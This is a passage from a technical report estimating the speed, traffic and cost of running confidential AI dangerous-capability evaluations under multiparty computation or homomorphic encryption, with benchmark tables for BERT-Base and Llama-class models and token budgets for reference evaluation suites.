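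A newer system, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), makes the keys smaller. It replaces Sigma's separately designed protocols for each function with a compiler that reduces every such function to two standard operations, a batch of comparisons and a table lookup. The table gives the paper's measurements for one BERT-Base pass over 128 tokens.

| | Sigma | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Online time | 1.61 s | 1.15 s |
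| Online traffic per party | 1.06 GB | 0.89 GB |
| Time to make the keys | 1.32 s | 1.08 s |
| Key size | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |

The keys are still about 15 times as large as one party's online traffic. The online times also come from a very fast connection, where communication took FuseFSS only 0.13 seconds. Ma and colleagues calculate that, excluding the keys, the same pass would take 3.4 seconds on a local network running at 1 gigabyte per second and 9.9 seconds on a slower link with a 4-millisecond delay.

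### Speeds with the offline work included

Huang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for pricing, because they measured both kinds of protocol on the same hardware and counted the offline phase. They tested two image classifiers and two language models, BERT-Tiny and BERT-Base, with one NVIDIA A6000 GPU for each party. They used an optimised version of CrypTen for share conversion. For function secret sharing, they used Sigma on the language models and a related system, Orca, on the image classifiers.

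The team ran both parties on one machine with separate resources and calculated the communication time from the number of message rounds and the amount of data, rather than sending data over real long-distance links. They did this for five networks, three wide-area with a 70-millisecond round trip and two local. To measure throughput, they processed 128 inputs together, because batching matters a great deal for MPC.

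On the medium wide-area link, at 1 gigabyte per second, BERT-Base completed 0.14 passes per second with share conversion and 0.042 with function secret sharing. A pass covers 128 tokens, so these rates are about 18 and 5 tokens per second. The table lists the rates in tokens per second for all five networks.

| Network | Bandwidth | Share conversion, offline work included | Function secret sharing, offline work included | Function secret sharing, online only |
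|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wide-area | 70 MB/s | 2 tokens/s | 0.4 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s |
| Medium wide-area | 1 GB/s | 18 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s |
| Fast wide-area | 50 GB/s | 36 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| Typical local | 1 GB/s | 22 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s |
| Fast local | 50 GB/s | 58 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s | 119 tokens/s |

These are tokens that the model reads, as in prefill, since BERT does not generate text.

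The last column shows how misleading online-only speeds can be. On the medium link, function secret sharing is about a third as fast as share conversion, but leaving out the offline work makes it look three times as fast. At 0.042 passes per second, each function secret sharing pass takes about 24 seconds, of which the online part takes 2.3. Nearly all of the remaining 21 seconds or so is spent sending keys, since Sigma's 18 to 19 gigabytes of keys take 18 to 19 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second.

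FuseFSS's smaller keys would help, but probably not enough to make it faster than share conversion. At 1 gigabyte per second, its 13.7 gigabytes of keys take 13.7 seconds to arrive, which limits the system to about 9 tokens per second however fast the GPUs are. Share conversion would still be about twice as fast for a long suite on such a link.

However, Huang and colleagues' figures for share conversion come from a version of CrypTen, the framework whose local rounding Gupta and colleagues call insecure. If the optimised version keeps that rounding, a secure one would be slower than 18 tokens per second.

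Huang and colleagues treat the wide-area links as the realistic case, because parties that must not collude seldom keep their servers in one place. An evaluator and a developer already distrust each other, so they might reasonably rent separate locked cages in the same data centre and connect them with a short cable. Share conversion is more than three times as fast on the fast local network as on the medium wide-area link. However, each side's hardware would then be within reach of the other's staff, so they would again have to pay for guards.

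### Can the keys be ready in advance?

The online speed of function secret sharing is the right one to quote if the keys are ready before the run, as they can be for a service with quiet periods in which to replenish them. Huang and colleagues simulated 200 jobs running a small image classifier on the slow link. The jobs needed 3.8 terabytes of keys in total. Once the stored keys ran out, throughput fell from about 6 images per second to 0.4, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds.

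A suite has no quiet periods, because the evaluator knows all the questions beforehand and wants to run them without a break. The evaluator could stockpile every key first, but the stock would be enormous even for BERT-Base, a model far too small to be worth testing. FuseFSS needs about 0.11 gigabytes of keys per token for that model, so the 2-million-token test from the first section would need over 200 terabytes.

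Reading the stored keys from disk also takes time. Huang and colleagues estimate that loading BERT-Base's keys at 1 gigabyte per second would cut throughput to 12 percent of the online-only figure. Several fast drives reading a combined 10 gigabytes per second would nearly eliminate the delay.

The keys don't depend on the questions, so the dealer could also deliver them on physical drives. That would avoid the slow link, but anyone who copied the drives on the way and later recorded the messages between the parties could remove the masks.

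*Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* warns buyers of commercial systems that a few companies advertising fast MPC for complex work turned out to decrypt part of the data or leave part of the processing unencrypted.

### Llama-class models

BERT-Base is tiny by current standards. *PermLLM* (2024) reports that cryptographic systems then needed at least several minutes and gigabytes of traffic to generate one token with a larger language model, even on near-ideal networks.

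Sigma was a large improvement on earlier systems. On two A6000 machines connected by a 9.4-gigabit local network, one pass over 128 tokens took 23.1 seconds and 12.1 gigabytes of traffic for Llama2-7B, and 37.6 seconds and 18.9 gigabytes for Llama2-13B. These figures exclude the offline phase. In an earlier timing, the 7-billion-parameter model took 27 seconds under Sigma, 73 times as long as the 0.37 seconds it took in clear text. The ratio would be higher against a clear-text server that handles many runs at once.

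Ma and colleagues published more recent tests with Llama-3.1-8B in 2026, and their results include the size of the keys. They used newer GPUs, one RTX PRO 6000 for each party.

| Tokens in the pass | Online time | Time to make the keys | Key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 s | 4.3 s | 83 GB |
| 32 | 7.7 s | 5.1 s | 109 GB |
| 64 | 10.6 s | 6.6 s | 160 GB |

FuseFSS has a smaller advantage over Sigma here than on BERT. It was 1.17 times as fast as Sigma on the 64-token pass and 1.05 times as fast on the 16-token pass. A smaller advantage would be expected if the awkward functions take up a smaller share of the running time in larger models.

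The results lie almost exactly on two straight lines:

online time ≈ 4.7 seconds + 0.092 seconds × tokens

key size ≈ 57 gigabytes + 1.6 gigabytes × tokens

Each decoding pass adds one token. Extending the lines to a single token gives about 4.8 seconds and 59 gigabytes of keys per generated token. This extrapolation leaves out the extra work of attending to a long context. At 1 gigabyte per second, the keys for one token would take about a minute to arrive.

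The fixed 57 gigabytes probably consist of one random mask for every weight, since they come to about 7 bytes for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, roughly the size of one mask. If so, the developer could mask the weights once and reuse those masks for every pass, because the weights stay the same throughout a suite and revealing the same masked weights again gives away nothing new. The text would still need fresh masks, but the keys would shrink to about 1.6 gigabytes per token.

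Even at that lower rate, the 2-million-token test would need 3.2 petabytes of keys, which would take 37 days to send at 1 gigabyte per second. Both sides would also have to confirm that the measured set-up protects the weights, because Ma and colleagues treat a model's parameters as public unless they state otherwise. Their method also works with secret weights, which a developer would insist on.

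Because each secure pass has a large fixed overhead, several tokens can be processed in little more time than one. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that securely decoding one token takes about as long as securely decoding several. In the Llama-3.1-8B figures, a pass over 16 tokens takes only about 30 percent longer than the extrapolated time for one. The paper's method adapts speculative decoding to MPC. The client guesses several tokens in clear text with a public model, and the secret model checks them in one secure pass. The measured speedups were 2.1 to 6.0 times.

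An evaluator could use the same trick by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The gain depends on how often that model guesses correctly. Ordinary connecting text would be easy to guess, but a dangerous-capability suite tests for abilities that public models may lack, and the guesses would tend to fail in passages that depend on those abilities. The lower end of the range is therefore a safer assumption.

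### What protection against cheating adds

Almost all of these speeds assume that both parties follow the protocol and at most try to learn from the messages they receive. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this honest-but-curious model a common assumption and notes that existing systems resist active attacks less well. Some deviations do little harm. For example, a party that stops sending messages can halt the run but learns nothing.

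Other deviations can expose the weights. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) warn that a client who breaks the rules of an honest-but-curious protocol can cause model parameters to leak. In an evaluation, the client would be the evaluator, or somebody who has broken into its computers. A contract would deter an honest institute, but a developer with a very valuable model would be unlikely to rely on that. Fang and colleagues' system defends against dishonest clients, but an evaluation also needs protection against a dishonest developer, who could break the rules to learn the questions.

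The standard defence is to attach a tag to every secret number. The parties hold shares of a secret key k, and for each number x they also hold shares of its tag, k × x. A party that alters its share of x cannot alter the tag to match without knowing k, so a later check exposes the change. *CompactTag* (2023) traces much of the extra running time to computing these tags for large matrix multiplications, which are otherwise the easy part of MPC.

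*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares an honest-but-curious protocol with one that detects cheating, running the same task under each in MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose MPC toolkit. With cheating detection, online time rose from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and traffic rose from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, a factor of almost 9.

The task was checking the robustness of a small image classifier, which is quite different from running a transformer. A general-purpose toolkit's performance is also a poor guide to what specialists could achieve. A purpose-built honest-but-curious program finished the same task in 4.3 seconds with 113 megabytes of traffic. A purpose-built program that protects against cheating might also do far better than the toolkit, but the study did not include one.

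Specialised systems exist for language models. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines function secret sharing with protection against cheating. It reports speeds 1.49 to 2.69 times those of Shark, the previous best system of this kind, and two-thirds less traffic on BERT-Base. These results show quick progress, but they compare two protected systems and do not measure the overhead relative to an unprotected one.

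Until someone measures that overhead on a transformer, a cautious estimate is 3 times the time and 9 times the traffic. For share conversion on the medium link, throughput would then fall from 18 tokens per second to about 6 if time grew by the measured factor of 3, or to 2 if the link were the bottleneck.

### Who makes the keys?

Sigma and FuseFSS both assume a trusted dealer. The dealer never sees the prompts, the weights or the messages between the parties, so it learns nothing on its own. But it knows every mask, so a developer who got the masks from it could unmask the evaluator's questions, and an evaluator who got them could recover the weights.

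This partly undermines the claim that MPC needs no trusted outsider. The two sides can choose the dealer, which could be a university or a government institute in a country they both accept, whereas only a few companies make suitable enclave chips. The dealer would need substantial equipment. For Llama-3.1-8B, making the keys for a 64-token pass took 6.6 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for the pass itself. The dealer would then have to send the keys out.

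Trusted chips can also do the dealer's job. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues use chips from several vendors, only to prepare the offline material. This again requires some trust in the chip makers, but less than an ordinary enclave evaluation does. The chips handle random masks and never the weights or prompts, so an attacker who broke into them would still need the messages from the run to recover either.

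The parties can also generate the random material themselves instead of relying on a dealer. Jandali and colleagues describe a setup protocol for this, and Gupta and colleagues mention both general and specialised protocols. These protocols need more computation and communication, which the Sigma and FuseFSS figures don't include.

BOLT, a two-party system that combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, gives a rough idea of how much time and traffic MPC needs without a dealer. When Ma and colleagues ran it on CPUs, one BERT pass over 128 tokens took five to six minutes and 58 gigabytes of traffic. The time is not comparable with their GPU results, but traffic depends much less on the hardware. BOLT's 58 gigabytes is nearly four times what FuseFSS needs for a BERT-Base pass, counting FuseFSS's keys and its online messages in both directions.

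## The case for homomorphic encryption: almost no traffic, far more computing

Much of the time and money in MPC goes to moving data between the two sides. FHE needs hardly any traffic, because the developer's server does all the computing. The evaluator needs no GPUs, no dealer and no fast connection, and the weights stay on the developer's machines.

The cost of FHE is also easier to predict. Huang and colleagues estimated that a single pass of BERT-Base under FHE would take 149 seconds on each of their five networks. With offline work included, share conversion took between 5 and 243 seconds, depending on the network, and function secret sharing took between 6 and 301. An evaluator can budget for FHE by counting GPU-hours, and faster GPUs lower the bill directly, whereas long-distance networks improve slowly.

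One part of the model, the embedding table, may still have to leave the developer's servers. A language model first uses this table to look up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In Themis, the system that Fan and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B, the client does this lookup and encrypts the result, so it needs a copy of the table. The table contains about 525 million of the model's 8 billion parameters. A developer with a secret model would have to hand the table over or have its server do the lookup on encrypted tokens, which takes more computing.

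### Packing, noise and bootstrapping

All the systems described here use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, though one combines it with a second scheme. With the usual settings, a CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in positions called slots. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate a ciphertext, which shifts all its numbers by a chosen number of slots. It can't directly pick out a single number. The arrangement of data in the slots, called packing, therefore determines how many operations each step of the model needs.

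To multiply an encrypted vector by a weight matrix, the server can work along the matrix's diagonals. Take a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and an encrypted vector (5, 6). The server multiplies the vector by the main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product. For a matrix A and a vector x of any width,

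Ax = sum over k of (diagonal k of A) × (x rotated by k slots),

where the multiplication is slot by slot and each diagonal wraps around at the edge of the matrix.

Rotations are among the slowest operations, so researchers look for packings that need fewer of them. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix multiplications in one BERT-Base pass need 22,224 rotations under THOR, an earlier system, and 9,648 with MOAI's own packing.

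Each multiplication also uses up one level of a limited noise budget. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under FHE, allows 13 levels. At level zero, the server has to bootstrap the ciphertext before multiplying it again. One bootstrapping takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100 in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a compiler for encrypted inference on one or more GPUs. A model needs a great many bootstrappings, which took 80 percent of MOAI's time for BERT-Base on an A100 (an older data-centre GPU), 59 percent of Cachemir's time per generated token, and 21 percent of the time for a typical layer in Themis.

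At Cachemir's settings, a ciphertext with all 13 levels left is about 10 megabytes, roughly 150 times the size of the same numbers stored at two bytes each. This is still little traffic by MPC standards. The embeddings of a 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B fit into 16 ciphertexts, or about 160 megabytes. The evaluator also has to send evaluation keys, which the server needs for rotations and for multiplying ciphertexts. *Cerium* puts these at 10 to 50 gigabytes, but the server can use the same keys for the whole suite. FuseFSS, the MPC system, needs 160 gigabytes of fresh keys for a single 64-token pass of a model of the same size.

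### Polynomials in place of softmax

A polynomial can follow a curve such as an activation function closely, but only over a fixed range of inputs. A wider range takes a polynomial of higher degree, which uses up more levels. Softmax, with its exponentials and division, is especially awkward. Themis keeps the range narrow with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² ÷ sum over j of softmax(x)ⱼ².

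For example, the server divides the scores by 4, computes the exponentials over the resulting narrow range, and then squares and rescales twice to undo the division. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds of squaring and rescaling, and the last layer needs five.

Developers choose the ranges by running sample text through the model. Fan and colleagues widen the range they observe by a factor of 1.2 as a safety margin. A range that is too narrow can ruin the result, because polynomials grow very quickly outside it. Zhang and colleagues criticize NEXUS, an early FHE system for language models, for using too narrow a range. Its approximation of BERT's activation function covers inputs from −8 to 8, but they observed inputs from −20 to 10.

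This is a particular risk in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Fan and colleagues compared encyclopaedia articles with general web text and found similar ranges in all but a few places in the model. Exploit code or genetic sequences might produce different ranges, and the server cannot detect when an encrypted value leaves its range. The developer would have to calibrate the model on public text of the same kind as the secret questions. The evaluator could then compare encrypted and clear-text answers to some public questions before the real run.

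Within the right range, the losses are small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B scored 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points lower on three language-understanding benchmarks when the input was encrypted. Themis's polynomials, tested without encryption, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 12.67 to 12.79 on encyclopaedia text. Cachemir's approximations left perplexity unchanged. But as with Sigma, none of these tests involved an answer thousands of tokens long.

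### Memory

The weights stay unencrypted, but the server must encode them as polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts, and the encoding makes them much larger. Llama-3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but *Cerium* puts the memory needed for encrypted inference at 112 terabytes for this model and 1.5 terabytes for BERT-Base. Its compiler uses a regularity in the encoding to shrink the total about a hundredfold without loss. Themis instead encodes the weights as it needs them and reuses each encoding for many tokens, so it never needs more than 59 gibibytes of GPU memory.

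The encrypted key-value cache is a more serious problem for agents. In Cachemir, it takes up about 17 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, about 130 times as much as the ordinary cache. A 128,000-token transcript would need 2.1 terabytes, and the server would have to compute with all of it at every decoding step.

### BERT-Base as a yardstick

Huang and colleagues' figure of 149 seconds can be compared directly with MPC, because they used the same model, input length and type of GPU for both. The figure works out to 1.2 GPU-seconds per token, or 0.86 tokens per second. On the medium wide-area link, share conversion reached 18 tokens per second with two GPUs, about 21 times as fast. FHE was already competitive on the slow link, where share conversion was only about two and a half times as fast as FHE and function secret sharing was about half as fast as FHE.

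The 149 seconds are partly an extrapolation. Huang and colleagues used NEXUS, and the largest layer needed about 112 gigabytes of memory, more than their GPU had, so they timed a smaller layer and scaled the result up. Zhang and colleagues also report that the output of one NEXUS step is not packed in the way the next step requires. The published timings don't include the conversion, so a working version of NEXUS would be slower.

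Newer systems are much faster, however. The table gives results for a full 12-layer pass of BERT-Base over 128 tokens.

| System | GPU | Time per pass | GPU-seconds per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 1 A6000 | 149 s | 1.2 | Partly extrapolated |
| THOR | 1 A100 | 602 s | 4.7 | Measured |
| MOAI | 1 H200 | 141 s | 1.1 | Measured, averaged over 256 inputs |
| TurboFHE | 1 A100 | 24.6 s | 0.19 | Measured |
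| TurboFHE | 1 H100 | 15.0 s | 0.12 | Measured |

TurboFHE on an H100 processes 8.5 tokens per second, which reduces share conversion's lead on the medium link from 21-fold to about twofold. The H100 is a stronger GPU than the A6000, so this comparison somewhat favors FHE. But a better GPU would help MPC less on such a link, because MPC spends much of its time there on communication.

### Reading a prompt with Llama-3-8B

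Several groups have now run encrypted prefill of Llama-3-8B through all 32 layers. All results in the next table are for this model.

| System | GPU | Input | Total time | GPU-seconds per prefill token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's packing, adapted | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 1,652 s | 12.9 | Measured |
| Themis | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 366 s | 2.9 | Measured |
| TurboFHE | 1 A100 | 128 tokens | 157 s | 1.2 | Measured |
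| TurboFHE | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 94.5 s | 0.74 | Measured |
| TurboFHE | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 25.3 s | 1.6 | Measured |
| MOAI | 1 GPU | 8 tokens | 225 s | 28 | Added up from parts, averaged over a batch |

Fan and colleagues measured the first two rows themselves, with the same weights and encryption settings, so the 4.5-fold difference reflects the packing and the GPU code written for it. When they adapted THOR's packing to Llama-3-8B, the server spent more time preparing weights than computing with them. Each encoded piece of a weight matrix fitted only one arrangement of the input, and a single layer needed 425,984 pieces. Themis arranges the data so that one encoded piece can be used with many ciphertexts. In the first layer, this cut the time for packing and encoding weights from 30 seconds to 1 second.

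TurboFHE is 3.9 times as fast as Themis on one H100. It uses the packing and polynomials of Sylph, an earlier system whose code is not public, and compiles them into efficient GPU programs. Sylph's own reported time was 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, and TurboFHE took 85 seconds on the same type of GPU.

Splitting one prompt across eight GPUs shortens the wait but more than doubles the GPU time per token, because the GPUs have to exchange data and wait for each other. An evaluator with thousands of separate questions would do better to give each GPU its own prompt.

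MOAI's result is hard to compare with the others because Zhang and colleagues timed the components separately, added up the times, and averaged the total over many inputs packed into the same ciphertexts. By their packing formula, a full batch holds 4,096 inputs of 8 tokens each. At 225 seconds per input, a full batch would occupy one GPU for more than ten days.

At this model size, FHE compares surprisingly well with MPC for reading prompts. On RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, TurboFHE needs 0.67 GPU-seconds per token. FuseFSS needs about 0.33 in a 64-token pass, counting both parties' GPUs but not the work of making keys. But even at the lower estimate of 1.6 gigabytes of keys per token, sending the keys for one token at 1 gigabyte per second takes 1.6 seconds, in which a single GPU running TurboFHE could read two tokens.

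### Generating an answer

Generating text under FHE is far slower than reading it, even with Cachemir's encrypted key-value cache. Yu and colleagues timed the components of one Llama-3-8B layer on an A100 and got a total of 3.02 seconds. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take an estimated 97 GPU-seconds per generated token, with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. They did not time the whole model, and the estimate leaves out the final step that turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token.

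The 97 seconds include each generated token's share of the work on the prompt. Decoding alone takes about 85 seconds per token. The same figures imply about 85 seconds for each prompt token too, so Cachemir apparently processes the prompt no faster for having all of it at the start. A separate prefill system such as TurboFHE would be far better for the prompt if the two could use the same cache format, but nobody has shown such a combination.

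On an A100, generating a token with Cachemir therefore takes about 70 times as much GPU time as reading one with TurboFHE. TurboFHE can read a 128-token prompt in the time Cachemir needs to generate two tokens.

The main reason is that a single token leaves most of each ciphertext empty. The token's vector of 4,096 numbers fills one-eighth of the slots, but the server has to carry out each operation on the whole ciphertext. Cachemir fills the remaining slots with copies of the vector, so one multiplication can handle several diagonals of the weight matrix. For a matrix of Llama-3-8B's width, this cuts the number of rotations from 252 to 52. It does little to speed up bootstrapping, which takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer.

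*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the nonlinear functions, including the bootstrapping they require, account for more than 70 percent of Cachemir's decoding time. It presents a newer system that speeds them up by combining CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that encrypts one number at a time and can look up any function in a table while it clears the noise. TFHE is inefficient for the exponentials in softmax, since there is one for every earlier token, but it suits the division, because each softmax needs only one reciprocal. For a softmax over 1,024 tokens, CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds, TFHE alone took 57.9, and CKKS with TFHE only for the reciprocal took 22.2.

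An ordinary TFHE lookup table is too coarse for this because it has only about 2,000 entries to cover a very wide range of inputs. ROSETTA divides the range into segments and places more entries where the function changes fastest. It raised the model's perplexity by 1.4 percent on average, while an earlier hybrid system with a single table more than doubled it.

Overall, ROSETTA decodes 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir. If the same gain applied to Cachemir's GPU figure, a generated token would take 46 to 65 GPU-seconds instead of 97.

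Zhang and colleagues report 27 seconds for a one-token input to Llama-3-8B. This looks better still, but the token has no earlier text to attend to, and the figure is again an average over a batch. MOAI has no key-value cache, so to write a real answer it would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

By comparison, the FuseFSS estimate of 4.8 seconds per generated token on two GPUs comes to 9.6 GPU-seconds, not counting the keys. MPC therefore uses clearly less GPU time than homomorphic encryption to write answers, but it loses much of its speed advantage if the keys travel over a slow link.

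### Who picks the next token?

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, 128,256 of them for Llama-3-8B. Somebody has to choose the next token from these scores, but the server cannot read them.

The simplest solution is for the evaluator to decrypt the scores, choose a token, and send back its encrypted embedding. The scores fit into four ciphertexts, and a round trip of 70 milliseconds adds little to the more than a minute of computing that each token takes. The evaluator's computer has to stay connected throughout the run, which is not difficult for an organisation running a test. For agent tasks, the evaluator needs the decrypted text anyway to carry out the agent's commands.

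The drawback is that the evaluator receives the full list of scores, which reveals more about the model than the text alone. *Cerium*'s security guarantees explicitly exclude attacks that copy a model from its outputs. A developer worried about such attacks would have to limit the number of queries by contract or keep the scores encrypted.

To keep the scores encrypted, the server has to find the highest one without reading any of them. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds for this step with a method from NEXUS. That would add less than 3 percent to Cachemir's 97 seconds, but three complications remain.

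First, always taking the highest score gives practically the same answer every time, so the evaluator would learn little more from five attempts at a question than from one. The evaluator could restore the variation by sending encrypted random numbers for the server to add to the scores, but this would add traffic. Second, the chosen token is still encrypted, so the server has to look up its embedding under encryption. Third, the server cannot tell when the answer is complete. Unless the evaluator checks from time to time, the server has to keep generating up to a fixed maximum length, and the evaluator pays for the unneeded tokens.

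For these reasons, decrypting every token is the better choice for most evaluations.

### How quickly the cost is falling

On one H100, the time for encrypted prefill of Llama-3-8B has fallen from 12.9 GPU-seconds per token with the adapted THOR packing to 0.74 with TurboFHE, a factor of 17. Packing explains only part of this speedup. For BERT-Base, You and colleagues cut the time on an A100 from 602 seconds to 24.6 by running THOR's own method through their compiler.

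The gains for text generation look even larger, but some of them can happen only once. Yu and colleagues calculate that Cachemir is 67 times as fast as THOR on ordinary processors. Most of that speedup comes from a key-value cache, which THOR lacked. Moving from ordinary processors to a GPU made Cachemir another 158 times as fast. Future systems will start with both advantages, so ROSETTA's improvement of 1.5 to 2.1 times may be a better guide to future gains.

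By the simple formula in the first section, a chip running a clear-text model of this size with a full batch needs about 16 microseconds per token. Encrypted prefill takes roughly 46,000 times as long, and encrypted generation about 5 million times as long. Real clear-text servers are slower than the formula suggests, which would reduce both ratios, but encrypted inference would still be far slower.

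Llama-3-8B is also the largest model in any of these tests, and it is far too weak to need a dangerous-capability evaluation. Still, the full 32-layer runs show that errors need not build up uncontrollably in a deep model. In TurboFHE's run, the last layer's decrypted output differed from the correct values by only 0.035 percent.

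## How many tokens a full suite needs

The cost of running a suite is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A set of written questions needs tens of millions of tokens, while a set of long agent tasks can need tens of billions. When a technique costs thousands of times as much as computing on clear text, that difference can determine whether an evaluation is feasible.

### What developers and institutes run now

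Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model. The basic biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) total 646 questions. Half come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which belongs to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each VCT question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the true ones. Another 60 questions are ordinary multiple choice with four options, and 264 need a short written answer.

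Harder biology tests give the model data and programming tools. In one OpenAI test, the model receives measurements for 5,000 variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy and predicts how well 1,100 others will package genetic material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar test in five versions, which differ in the tools and training data available. The model made eight attempts at each version, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt, so the test could use up to 80 million tokens.

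Cyber tests have more items. OpenAI's card gives sizes for five benchmarks, totaling 1,377 tasks. The largest, ExploitGym, has 869 known software vulnerabilities, and for each the model must write an attack that runs its own code on the target. Anthropic also uses ExploitGym for its more recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In SRE-Bench, the model has to work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI's experts also supervised a few open-ended attacks, including one on a web browser that first succeeded after 29 hours. The security company Irregular ran another 258 challenges.

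To test the model's AI research ability, OpenAI had it track down 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, enter 72 machine-learning competitions and improve small language models in 12 five-hour tasks.

Outside evaluators tend to publish more about how many times they repeat each test. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with at least 10 attempts per question, and at least 20 on a set of protein-design tasks that the model often refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the UK AI Safety Institute) has two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent attacks in many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 10 attempts at each range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

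| Test | Run by | Items | Attempts per item and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 322 questions | At least 10 |
| World-Class Bio | SecureBio | 96 open questions | At least 10 |
| Protein-design workflow (ABLE) | SecureBio | 9 agent tasks | At least 20 |
| RNA sequence design | Anthropic | 1 agent task | 8, up to 1 million tokens |
| Viral shell prediction | Anthropic | 5 versions of 1 task | 8, up to 2 million tokens |
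| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 41 vulnerabilities | 5 |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 262 programs | 4 |
| Cyber ranges | AISI | 2 networks | 10, up to 100 million tokens |

Developers may also run the same tests on several versions of a model. Anthropic ran its biology tests on multiple snapshots from training and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, then reported the highest score for each test. The totals below are for one version, so testing four versions would take four times as many tokens.

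Evaluators often have access to a model for only a short time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. AISI had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and did not complete its agent tests of how easily the model can be monitored. A secure evaluation that takes months could not be finished in such a short period, whatever it cost.

Published details are patchy, especially for older models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against a list of what a reader needs to know about a test. The report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one set of protocol questions and 8 of 22 for another set on biological risk. A reference suite therefore has to rely partly on assumptions, particularly about answer length.

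### Three reference suites

The three suites below use round numbers close to current practice.

| Suite | Items | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question suite | 5,000 questions | 5 | 500 input, 2,000 generated | 62.5 million |
| Agent suite | 200 tasks | 5 | Up to 2.5 million | 2.5 billion |
| Long-run suite, tasks | 80 tasks | 5 | Up to 50 million | 20 billion |
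| Long-run suite, cyber ranges | 2 ranges | 10 | Up to 100 million | 2 billion |
| Long-run suite, total | | | | 22 billion |

The question suite has 5,000 items, more than any published biology set. OpenAI's 646 questions, SecureBio's 96 on rare expert knowledge and its 542 prompts for testing refusals total 1,284. With 5,000, an evaluator could also cover chemical, nuclear and cyber knowledge in similar depth. The suite's 25,000 answers take 12.5 million input tokens and 50 million generated ones. The weakest assumption is the answer length of 2,000 tokens. If a model reasoned for 10,000 tokens per answer, the total would rise from 62.5 million to about 262 million.

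The agent suite uses AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. It has 200 tasks, close to the 226 in Irregular's largest set. An evaluator could also include software tasks like those that METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, used to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The suite is a moderate workload by a developer's standards. OpenAI's five cyber benchmarks require at least 2,327 runs, counting the stated repeats, and would use 5.8 billion tokens at 2.5 million per run.

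The long-run suite follows AISI's more demanding experiments, with 50 million tokens per task and 100 million per attempt at a cyber range.

The token counts for these suites don't include the computing that the tasks themselves require. OpenAI's 12 tasks on improving language models take up to 60 hours on an H100 for a single pass, because the agent has to train a model each time. The evaluator can usually do that work in clear text on its own machines. The same goes for grading written answers, since the evaluator receives them anyway.

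### How much of an agent's text is new

An agent's token total includes the whole transcript again at every step, although a server with a key-value cache processes each part only once. These estimates assume that 10 percent of an agent's tokens are newly processed and that the model generates half of those. That gives 250 million newly processed tokens for the agent suite, 125 million of them generated, and 2.2 billion for the long-run suite, 1.1 billion of them generated. All 62.5 million tokens in the question suite count as new, though a server could avoid processing up to 10 million of them by keeping each question in its cache for all five attempts.

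A simple model of an agent run gives some idea of whether 10 percent is reasonable. Suppose that every step adds the same amount of text and the transcript is never shortened. At step k, the model works with k pieces of text, so over n steps it handles n(n + 1)/2 pieces, of which n are new:

share of newly processed tokens = 2 ÷ (n + 1).

The share is 10 percent for a run of 19 steps and 2 percent for the 100-step agent in the first section. In very long runs the share stops falling this way, because the transcript eventually outgrows what the model can take in and the agent has to condense it. From then on, the share is roughly the text added per step divided by the average length of the transcript. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step to a transcript averaging 50,000 would have a share of 10 percent.

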